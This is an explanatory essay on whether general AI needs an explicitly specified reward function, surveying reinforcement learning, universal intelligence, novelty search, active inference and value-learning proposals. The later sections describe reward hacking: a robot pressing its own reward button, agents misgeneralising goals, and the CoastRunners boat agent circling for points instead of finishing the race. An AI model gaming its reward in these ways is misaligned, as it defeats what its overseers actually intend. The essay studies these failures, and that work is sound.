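# Whether artificial general intelligence requires an explicitly specified reward function

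## What a reward function is and what "requires" could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and carry out the wide range of tasks humans can, though researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies. A reward function is a rule that assigns a numerical score to what happens as a machine acts, and a large branch of AI trains machines by adjusting them until they score well. Some researchers hold that a generally intelligent machine must have such a function at its core, written by its designers, along with some built-in reflexes and detectors. Others think broad ability can arise without one, for example from learning to predict text. Still others doubt that anybody could write a function precise enough to capture what people want. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about the word "requires", which people use to make quite different claims.

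### The loop of acting and scoring

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system, called the agent, acts, receives a score, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) describes the standard cycle. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment (whatever the agent interacts with) sends back an observation and a reward, which is a single number. For a robot that carries medicine around a hospital, the action might be a turn of the wheels, the observation a camera image, and the reward +10 when a package reaches the right ward. The reward function is the rule that produces the +10, and the reward signal is the series of rewards the agent receives.

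The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. It can be a small lookup table or a large neural network. Once training is over, a system needs only its policy to act, so a reward function can shape the system during training and then play no further part.

Actions have delayed effects, so the next reward is a poor guide to what to do. RL therefore evaluates a course of action by its discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

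G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey of the field, gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, as long as the discount factor γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. An agent with γ at 0 considers only the immediate reward.

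A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures performance over the long run. A difference that matters more for what follows is that the agent is given its reward but has to estimate value from experience. That estimate can be wrong even when the reward function is exactly what the designers intended. In practice, "value function" usually means this learned estimate.

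Some agents also have a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. An agent with a world model can compare plans before acting, while an agent without one has to learn by trial and error, which often takes many more attempts. World models are optional in RL, but an agent that learns one often learns to predict rewards as well, so it can end up with an approximate copy of its reward function.

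### Two routes, with numbers

Suppose the hospital robot can take either of two three-step routes to its destination. On the ramp route, it uses battery power on the first two steps (−1 each) and delivers the medicine on the third (+10). On the flat route, it collects a used tray at each step (+2) but arrives too late for the delivery to count. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Route | Rewards | Return | Return with signs flipped |
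|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | −1, −1, +10 | −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = **6.2** | **−6.2** |
| Flat | +2, +2, +2 | 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = **5.42** | **−5.42** |

The robot should take the ramp because that route has the higher value, although its first step brings a lower reward than the first step on the flat route. After one step up the ramp, the remaining return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and an agent that has learned to estimate this return will accept the initial −1.

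Now suppose a programmer types a minus sign in front of the reward function. The ranking reverses and the robot takes the flat route, because −5.42 is greater than −6.2. The learning algorithm, the sensors and the map of the building are the same, and the robot is just as good at finding the highest-scoring plan. If it weren't limited to these two routes, it would find plans that score higher. Standing still scores 0, which beats both routes. Driving up and down the ramp forever, at what is now +1 a step, scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

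The robot's choice depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function. With the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.8, the ramp is worth 4.6 and the flat route 4.88, so the robot collects trays and the medicine arrives late.

### Utility, loss and "explicitly specified"

Utility functions are often confused with reward functions. A utility function ranks outcomes by assigning them numbers. It can describe or guide choices without being used for training. For example, an economist may fit one to a shopper's purchases, but the shopper never receives a signal from it. A utility function can also apply to a whole history at once. If the hospital wants the robot to visit every ward exactly once, whether a visit to ward 6 is good depends on where the robot has already been, which can't be determined from its current location alone. Murphy treats maximising expected reward as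 one instance of maximising expected utility. A utility function over whole histories can be converted into a reward for each step only under certain conditions.

A loss function measures the error that training reduces. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.25 to the word that actually comes next in a text. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. The text provides the right answer at every step and stays the same whatever the model predicts. A reward, by contrast, scores what the agent did without showing what it should have done, and the agent's actions change what it meets next.

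Inconsistent terminology makes it easy to confuse objectives with reward functions. Control engineers minimise costs where RL researchers maximise rewards, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes "cost functions built by evolution" that might train different parts of the cerebral cortex. Every trained network has an objective, almost by definition, but under the definitions above, not every trained network has a reward function. Stretching "reward" to cover any training objective would leave nothing to dispute.

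The reward function can also be drawn either inside or outside the agent. *Reinforcement Learning*, the lecture slides for Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, places the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Murphy's opening diagram has the agent compute rewards internally, by comparing its own state with a goal. The mathematics can accommodate both. An animal's hunger, for instance, arises inside its body but outside the part of its brain that learns where food is. Anyone who claims that an AGI must "contain" a reward function therefore needs to say what counts as the AGI.

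"Explicitly specified" means written down by the designers in advance, as opposed to learned from data or left implicit in training. The +10 for a delivery is explicit. Murphy's survey describes a reward that is not, used for agents that follow typed instructions in the video game Minecraft. It is hard to write a test that can tell from a single moment of play whether an agent has satisfied an instruction such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". The researchers instead trained a network called MineCLIP on a large collection of videos paired with text. MineCLIP takes the last several frames of play and the instruction, and outputs a score for how well they match. It is a learned reward model, which means that the designers specify how the network is trained, and the network learns from data how to score play instead of following hand-written scoring code.

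The exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying an action that the agent has rarely tried in that situation, is harder to classify. A programmer writes the formula in advance, so it is explicit. But the formula contains no term for anything people care about, so an agent trained on it alone would have an explicitly specified reward function even though its designers had never stated what they wanted done.

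### Four claims inside one question

The claim that AGI requires a reward function could mean at least four things, and a person can accept each one while denying the next.

The mildest reading of "requires" is that one can describe any goal as the maximisation of some reward. The best-known version of this claim is the "reward hypothesis". Murphy thinks its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", and Sutton and Barto, asking whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal, answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Taken loosely enough, the claim is trivial. If a machine always does the same thing in the same situation, as even a dishwasher might, one can define a reward of 1 for doing that thing and 0 for anything else, and the machine maximises that reward perfectly. But this reward was invented after the fact and played no part in making the machine.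 Somebody who believes that a language model got its abilities from predicting text can accept that some reward function describes its behaviour and still deny that a reward produced it.

That person denies a claim about training, that general intelligence arises only if a reward signal shapes the system. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues, argues that the pursuit of reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. Even if that is right, reward may not be necessary, because some other kind of training might also be enough.

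A stronger claim, about design, is that the finished system must contain a fixed reward function written by its makers. The Minecraft work shows how someone could accept the training claim and reject this one. A reward signal shapes an agent trained on MineCLIP's scores, but nobody wrote a rule about sheep. If MineCLIP were deleted after training, the agent would also keep playing. A Minecraft player is far from AGI, so the case does not refute the design claim. It does show that reward can shape a system without its makers writing a reward function into it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

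The strongest claim is that a system needs hardwired routines, such as detectors, reflexes or drives, as well as a reward function. *Reward is enough* shows how one might resist this claim. Its kitchen robot has one goal, a reward signal that measures cleanliness. Its squirrel can be understood as pursuing a single reward, such as the relief of hunger, and to do that well it needs to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. An engineer persuaded by this picture could write one fixed cleanliness score and expect the robot to learn sight, planning and memory in order to raise it, with no built-in fear of hot stoves. But the robot still needs a detector to turn camera images into a cleanliness score. The engineer can reply that this detector belongs to the reward function and that the robot needs no others. This seems fair, but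 it means that the line between the design claim and the routines claim depends partly on what is counted as part of the reward function.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, comes closest to claiming that AGI requires an explicitly specified reward function, at least for one kind of machine. As Asterisk summarises his account of the brain, a Learning Subsystem learns from experience during the animal's life, and a mostly hardwired Steering Subsystem sets its goals and sends it reward signals. Byrnes (2026), in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, argues that an AGI built on similar principles would have a "reward function slot" in its source code. This claim applies only if programmers build AGI like a brain, and it leaves open whether they could build it another way. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes argues for preparing for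 any plausible path to AGI, and mentions, without defending it, his belief that people will very likely take the brain-like path. "Requires" can thus mean that no other design is possible or, more weakly, that no other design is likely to get there first, and people often present evidence for the weaker reading as evidence for the stronger.

### Why it matters for alignment

Byrnes defines the technical alignment problem as building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intend. Other researchers require more of alignment, for example that the AGI share the values of its supervisor or of humanity. On any of these definitions, it matters where a machine's goals come from.

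If an AGI needs a reward function, somebody has to choose it. Byrnes worries that programmers can write any reward function they like, that the wrong one would produce an AGI "callously indifferent to human welfare", and that nobody yet knows what the right one is. A reward function that always returned zero would not solve the problem. Byrnes notes that it would make MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, produce random outputs forever. The hospital robot would likewise have no basis for choosing between its two routes, because both would return zero. The MuZero example is convincing about reinforcement learners, which have no other source of direction, but it does not apply to systems that learn in some other way.

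If an AGI does not need a reward function, its goals must come from somewhere else. In a language model, they might come from the people whose writing it learned to imitate, the examples its developers selected, or the instructions a user types. Byrnes thinks that the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly from imitation and that this has alignment benefits, though he also thinks it limits what they can work out for themselves. Developers of such a system still influence its goals through their choice of data, but there may be no single line of code for an outsider to inspect. Even if a reward function is written in code, reading it would not reliably reveal the agent's goal, because a trained agent can end up pursuing a goal that differs from the reward it was trained on.

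## Intelligence defined as reward maximisation, and early designs without reward (1998–2012)

The reward hypothesis comes from researchers associated with Sutton and Barto's textbook, first published in 1998. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues date Sutton's statement of it to 2004, and on their slides they also credit Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher.

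The reward hypothesis expresses every goal as a single number, so its defenders must assign relative values to any two outcomes. If the hospital robot gets +10 for a delivery and −1,000 for knocking over a visitor, then 101 deliveries outweigh one injured visitor. Because the number is an expected total, an even chance of +20 or nothing is as good as a certain +10. Bowling and colleagues later worked out the conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's dogmas. Long before these papers, two researchers had used much the same idea to define intelligence.

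### A definition with reward built in

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit machines as well as people. They collected ten definitions from psychologists, none of which mentions reward, and looked for what they had in common. Most describe somebody who succeeds at something in surroundings they don't fully know. Legg and Hutter summarised this as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

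Anyone who tests an agent this way has to tell it its goal. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent could have only one. They also considered explaining it in language, but that would rule out agents that don't understand language, and it doesn't work well even on a dog or a cat. They settled on rewards, as animal trainers do, and gave the agent a reward signal to maximise. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to maximise reward, but the tester decides what earns it, so the same agent might have to win a game in one test and solve a puzzle in another.

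One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent player notices after a few rounds and changes its guess. The full measure adds up an agent's performance over every such game, puzzle or task that a computer could run:

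Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π (pi), is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. An environment, μ (mu), is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The set E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and in which total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter used this cap instead of a discount factor because they did not want their definition to depend on a choice of horizon. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 looks only about 20 steps ahead, and for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

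K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, so they halved an environment's weight for every extra bit in its program. They justified this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. The weighting ensures that agents that expect simple patterns do well on average.

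Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one gets a total of about 0.113. An agent with those scores reversed gets about 0.013. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, therefore scores badly, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

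The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K). As observations and rewards come in, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted them. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward across every possible future under every remaining hypothesis. Hutter proved that AIXI converges to the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Nobody can build AIXI or compute the measure exactly, because no program can compute K. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test by approximating it.

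Critics dispute different parts of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for weighting those environments. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel objects to using a single score. He thinks intelligence is open-ended, and that skill at achieving goals is one aspect of it alongside others such as joy and growth. He still recommends, in the same work, building practical AGI out of systems that seek "incremental reward maximization".

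For the question of whether AGI needs a reward function, the bigger difficulty is that Legg and Hutter put reward into their definition of intelligence. They needed a way to tell an agent its goal, chose a reward signal, and then defined intelligence as the ability to collect it. A high score on their measure therefore can't be evidence that intelligence depends on reward. They concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, but set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence.

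An agent has to use its rewards to score well on Legg and Hutter's measure. If two environments look identical, but one rewards turning left and the other rewards turning right, an agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both, so it can't do well in both. But it needs the rewards only because they are how it learns the task. If a sign on the wall read "turn left" or "turn right" as appropriate, an agent that could read and was disposed to follow signs would do perfectly without using the reward. Legg and Hutter had a fair reason to reject language in 2007, when requiring it would have excluded almost every machine, but that reason is weaker for machines that follow typed instructions.

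Their formula also places no limits on what is inside the agent. The agent could be a neural network, a lookup table or a person pressing keys. AIXI receives rewards through a channel but has no reward function of its own, because the rule that generates the rewards is part of the environment. So even a perfect score would not support the claim that an AGI must have a reward function written into it.

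### Searching for the best reward

Legg and Hutter's environments include rewards by definition, and RL theory in general doesn't cover where a reward function should come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed an answer modelled on evolution. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but animals receive signals about food, pain and warmth rather than about their prospects of having descendants. Evolution built in these signals because they tended to help animals reproduce.

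Their framework separates fitness from reward. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life from outside, and the agent never sees it. A reward function gives the agent signals to learn from during its life. The optimal reward function for a given learning agent and range of environments is the one that leads to the highest average fitness. To find it, one lets the agent live and learn with each candidate reward function in many sampled environments and records its fitness.

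Singh and colleagues did this by brute force in a simulated 6×6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. In the first experiment, food was always available in one corner and water in another, with the corners chosen at random for each life. The agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and a meal satisfied it for only one step. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

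The obvious candidate is a reward that copies fitness, with a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise. It did very poorly. Allowing a second number for all the other states helped, but many reward functions still beat the best one of this kind. The winner was:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | +1.0 |
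| Not hungry, not thirsty | +0.5 |

A hungry agent thus loses an extra 0.04 per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the fitness-based ones included some such penalty, and the agent performed best when the penalty was 0.04. If the penalty was too large, the agent focused on avoiding thirst and didn't eat often enough. The penalty gives the agent an immediate reason to drink. Without it, the agent has to learn that water matters from meals that come much later.

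In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes, and the agent could eat only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes then.

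These results suggest that an agent with limited time and a limited learning method often achieves the designer's goal better when its reward function is not an accurate statement of that goal. Some of the reasons are specific to the learner. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simple fitness reward failed partly because it was never negative. An agent whose estimates all start near zero tends to try something new after a familiar action earns a negative reward, which the fitness reward never gave. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), studied how to design rewards for such bounded agents.

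They also complicate the phrase "explicitly specified". People wrote the fitness function, but a search found the reward function, including the value −0.05, and it then stayed fixed for the agent's whole life. Such a reward function can also lead the agent to do things that don't raise its fitness. Opening empty boxes was useful because food came later. If food had never come, the agent would still have kept opening them, since its reward function did not depend on whether boxes were useful.

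The experiments can't show that an agent needs a reward function. Every candidate was a reward function for the same kind of learner, so the search could not have selected a design without one.

### Motives without reward

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, thought motivation without reward deserved more attention. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he argues that a creature can have motives because of how it is built, without expecting or receiving any reward for acting on them. A built-in mechanism detects a certain kind of situation and creates a motive directly.

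A robot could have the rule "when an unfamiliar object appears, form the motive of touching it". When someone puts an unfamiliar red block on the table, the rule adds "touch the red block" to the robot's current motives, and a planner works out how to move the arm. No part of the robot predicts that touching the block will feel good or score well, and the robot receives no numerical reward afterwards. It may still learn a lot about how objects roll, tip and slide. Evolution could favour such a rule because creatures that had it learned useful things, even if none of them ever wanted to learn.

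Sloman had been working towards this view for decades. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) observe that people have many independent motivators, so no top-level goal explains everything they do. Their design has motive generators, which produce motives, and motive comparators, which decide between them. It also allows for a mind's limited resources, which prevent it from attending to all of its motives at once.

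Having many motives does not rule out a reward function. The grid-world agent above had something like hunger and thirst, and a single table of four numbers covered both. A defender of reward is more likely to find it in the comparators. If each motive has a number for its importance and the robot acts on the largest, the robot is using something close to a utility function. But a comparator can also follow plain rules, such as "below 10% battery, charging comes first", without scoring the motives. Even when the robot does use numbers, it uses them to choose actions and is not trained on them, so they are not rewards.

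Learning is harder to account for in Sloman's position. When the robot reaches for the block and misses, something has to change for it to do better next time. The simplest fix is to strengthen whatever the robot did when it satisfies the current motive, but that is RL with a reward that depends on the motive. Alternatively, the robot can learn a world model by predicting the results of its movements, and the planner can use that model to choose what to do. Training then reduces a prediction error, and the robot gets better at touching blocks without any reward signal. The design is therefore coherent without reward, although Sloman's four-page article is a philosophical argument and doesn't show how much a machine built this way could learn to do.

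Sloman's robot depends heavily on hardwired routines but has no reward function, whereas advocates of brain-like AGI usually combine the two. Somebody, or some evolutionary process, still has to specify which situations produce which motives.

### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, raised a different objection to objectives, which was that measuring progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. They proposed a method called novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap, which people escape by first pushing their fingers together rather than pulling them apart. A search that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject that first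 push.

Novelty search breeds a population of candidates and selects those that behave differently from anything seen before. Each candidate's behaviour becomes a point in a space of possible behaviours. Its novelty score ρ (rho) is the average distance from that point to its k nearest neighbours, taken from the current population and an archive of past discoveries:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ

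In the main experiment, a simulated robot controlled by a small neural network had to get through a maze in a fixed time. The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit. Two versions of the experiment used NEAT, a method that evolves small neural networks into larger ones, with identical settings. One scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished. The other described each robot's behaviour by its finishing position and scored it by the squared distance from where other robots had finished. A third version picked each generation's parents at random. Runs lasted up to 250,000 evaluations.

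| Maze | Scored by closeness to exit | Scored by novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved, after 56,334 evaluations on average | 40 of 40, after 18,274 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the exit worked no better than choosing at random, because the search got stuck filling the dead ends with robots. Under novelty search, ending in a dead end no longer counted as new once many robots had done it, so the search stopped favouring it. In the open maze, which had two walls removed, a robot could always do something new by wandering into a different patch of empty space, and novelty search did not do significantly better than rewarding progress.

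For the purposes of training, novelty is mostly a reward under another name. Like the exploration bonus, it is a formula that programmers write in advance, and candidates that score well under it reproduce. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that the method "explicitly maximizes novelty". RL researchers easily fitted this kind of motivation into their framework. Singh and colleagues regard a built-in taste for exploring as one more primary reward, and Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, treats behaviour done for its own sake as a question within RL.

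Unlike an ordinary reward function, though, the score depends on the history of the search, so no fixed table of situations and numbers could replace it. Suppose k is 2, and a robot finishes 10 units from each of its two nearest neighbours. Its score is 100. If two later robots finish within 1 unit of that spot, the next one to finish there scores at most 1 for the same behaviour. The robots also never receive their scores, which the algorithm uses only to choose which networks to copy and alter. That is equally true of the robots bred on closeness to the exit, so it comes from evolving networks rather than from selecting for novelty.

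Lehman and Stanley's defence is that the score contains no information about where the exit is. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* goes further, arguing that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful guidance a measure of progress towards it can give. If that's right, a score for closeness to AGI, which is an extremely ambitious objective, might reward a long series of dead ends.

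But information about the goal still entered the search in other ways. The program had to check whether each robot had reached the exit, so that it could stop when one did. The experimenters also chose to describe behaviour by finishing position, which suits the goal of reaching a particular place. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this choice mattered. Recording a robot's position 200 times during a run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference. Nor did most attempts to make the finishing position less precise by dividing the maze into squares, and the method still worked with a grid of only four squares. When they described behaviour by distance from the exit alone, so that robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. So the description can be crude, but it has to distinguish the places that matter, and whoever chooses it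 has to know roughly which places those are.

The case for novelty search is therefore an argument against reward functions that encode what the designers want, but not against scoring rules in general. Lehman and Stanley do point to a process that may not have needed any scoring rule, citing biologists who argue that complexity in nature accumulates through random variation and that selection often holds it back. They describe this view as growing but controversial, and it concerns how complex organisms came about, not how an individual organism learns.

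### Acting to make a prediction come true

The most direct challenge came from neuroscience. Karl Friston and his colleagues at University College London claimed that an agent could learn adaptive behaviour without any "notion of reward, value or utility", using an approach they called active inference (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*).

An active inference agent has a model that predicts its observations, and it tries to keep its surprise low. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to an observation, which is also how a language model's loss is calculated. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so the agent reduces free energy, which is never smaller than surprise and is easier to calculate.

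In active inference, an agent can reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses in two ways. Someone who expects to be warm but finds that they are cold can revise the expectation, which is perception, or put on a coat, which is action. They will put on the coat only if the expectation of being warm persists despite the evidence. Such persistent expectations, which Friston and others call prior beliefs, play the role that goals play in other theories.

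Friston and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard control exercise. A car has to park partway up a steep hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope and gain momentum by rolling down. An agent that always moves towards its target gets stuck at the bottom. According to the paper's abstract, the active inference agent reproduced the policies that RL finds. It does so because it expects to follow a certain path through positions and speeds, and acts to make that expectation come true.

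A sceptic will say that the expectation is a reward in another form, and the arithmetic supports this, at least up to a point. Suppose the agent's prior beliefs give a probability of 0.8 to observing the car at its target and 0.2 to observing it anywhere else. The logarithms of these are −0.22 and −1.61, and they differ by 1.39, or ln 4. An RL agent that received a reward of ln 4 at the target and 0 elsewhere would prefer the target equally strongly. Rewards can also be converted into expectations. A reward of 10 for a delivery and 0 for none corresponds to expecting a delivery with a probability of about 0.99995. If the two prior probabilities were equal, the difference between their logarithms would be 0, and the agent would have no more reason to go to the target than an RL agent whose reward is always zero.

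The match no longer holds when the agent compares plans with uncertain results. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a mathematical synthesis of later work, lists the mountain car as an application of "KL or risk sensitive control". Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. An agent using it prefers the plan whose predicted results are closest to its prior beliefs.

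Suppose one plan always reaches the target, another reaches it 80% of the time, and the agent can always see where the car is. The certain plan has a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, from the prior beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. The 80% plan matches them exactly and has a divergence of 0, so the agent picks it. A reward maximiser with the rewards above picks the certain plan, which has an expected reward of 1.39 against 1.11. Expected reward is linear in the probability of success, so under any fixed pair of rewards the 80% plan can at most tie with the better of a plan that always succeeds and one that always fails.

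Active inference therefore differs from RL in more than terminology. The difference is not clearly an advantage, since a hospital would not want a robot that prefers to lose one package in five. Its engineers could fix this by setting the prior probability of delivery very close to 1, but the robot would then behave almost identically to an RL agent.

Proponents accused of covertly reintroducing reward reply that the existence of a translation doesn't show that reward is the more basic of the two. The full title of *What is value* offers "accumulated reward or evidence" as alternative answers. In the paper's version of the mountain-car problem, an agent that already knows how its world works infers what to do within a single attempt, without learning a policy by trial and error. *Active inference and learning* goes further by treating perception, action and learning as minimising the same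 free energy. It also reinterprets the standard RL methods for calculating value functions in terms of active inference. A more practical argument is that RL agents often need a separate device to make them explore, such as the random actions that Singh and colleagues gave theirs. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* treats this as a general feature of RL, though the box-opening agents show that a well-chosen reward can itself produce some of the exploration.

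This reply refutes the claim that an intelligent agent must have a separate reward signal and learn a value function from it, but the agent still has to be told what to bring about. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, one of the proponents' own papers, reports that its mountain-car agent finds the goal almost immediately "when supplied with a cost-function". It stresses that this cost function doesn't require a value function, which is a real difference from RL. But the cost function is still a rule the designers wrote for what the agent should avoid. The demonstration is also very small, with a single car described by position and speed, so it is weak evidence about what a broadly capable agent would need.

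A designer could avoid writing the goal down by letting the agent learn its prior beliefs. *What is value* describes the earlier mountain-car work roughly this way, as learning the parameters that control beliefs about trajectories. If an agent learned from examples of well-parked cars to expect to be parked, it would have a goal that nobody had specified as a reward or a cost. Its designers would still have to choose the examples, and if the agent learned the wrong expectation from them, it would try just as hard to fulfil it.

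## Attempts to write down what people want (2008–2022)

Designers have to know what goal to give a machine, whether they express it as a reward to maximise, a cost to avoid or an expectation to fulfil. This is easy for a maze or a board game. But several researchers came to think that nobody could accurately write down the goal for a machine that acts on people's behalf in the wider world, and some of them looked for ways to have the machine infer the goal from evidence.

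### Complex and fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in essays from the late 2000s and a 2011 conference paper that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures them. People want to be happy, but they also want friends, freedom and some surprises, and they would not give up the rest to get more of one. He also thought that values are fragile, so a nearly complete description could still lead to an almost worthless result. In one of his examples, a powerful machine that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky compared this to dialing one digit of a phone number wrong, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar.

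An omission matters more when the machine searches harder. Suppose the hospital robot's reward function doesn't mention visitors. A simple robot that follows a line on the floor will rarely hit a visitor, but one that can compare thousands of routes may find that the quickest goes through a crowded waiting room. Yudkowsky was concerned with machines far more capable than either, and he relied on thought experiments, so his argument is weaker for systems that optimise only a little.

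Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite other arguments from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics that human values are complex. But this complexity is mainly a reason not to write values by hand. Nobody can write a short rule for recognising a face either, but neural networks learn to do it from examples.

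In his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey argued that building an agent to maximise reward does not give it its makers' goals, even if rewards usually accompany what they want. If a nurse presses a button to give a hospital robot +10 for each delivery, the nurse wants medicine on the ward, but the robot is built to get the +10. A capable enough robot might press the button itself. Dewey concluded that AGIs based on RL would often work against people. He assumed that such an agent aims at reward, but later work on goal misgeneralisation found that agents can learn other goals.

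Dewey proposed building "value learners" instead. A value learner starts with many candidate utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities from observations. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates according to their probabilities. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to "count delivered packages" and 0.2 to "count button presses". If it delivers one package and the nurse then presses the button, it scores 1 under both, for an average of 1. If it presses the button three times itself, it scores 0 under the first and 3 under the second, for a weighted average of 0.6, so it delivers the package.

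If the agent could press the button ten times, though, the average would be 2 and it would do so. The designers of a value learner must choose the candidate utility functions, put them on comparable scales and write the rule for what counts as evidence, but they don't have to know the right function. Dewey's proposal, which was a definition rather than a working system, changes what people must specify.

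### The boat race

A few years later, a video game became the standard example of a badly chosen reward. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions*, a 2016 blog post, describes an RL agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

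The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. Meigs, a commentator at the Manhattan Institute, reports that it outscored human players by 20%.

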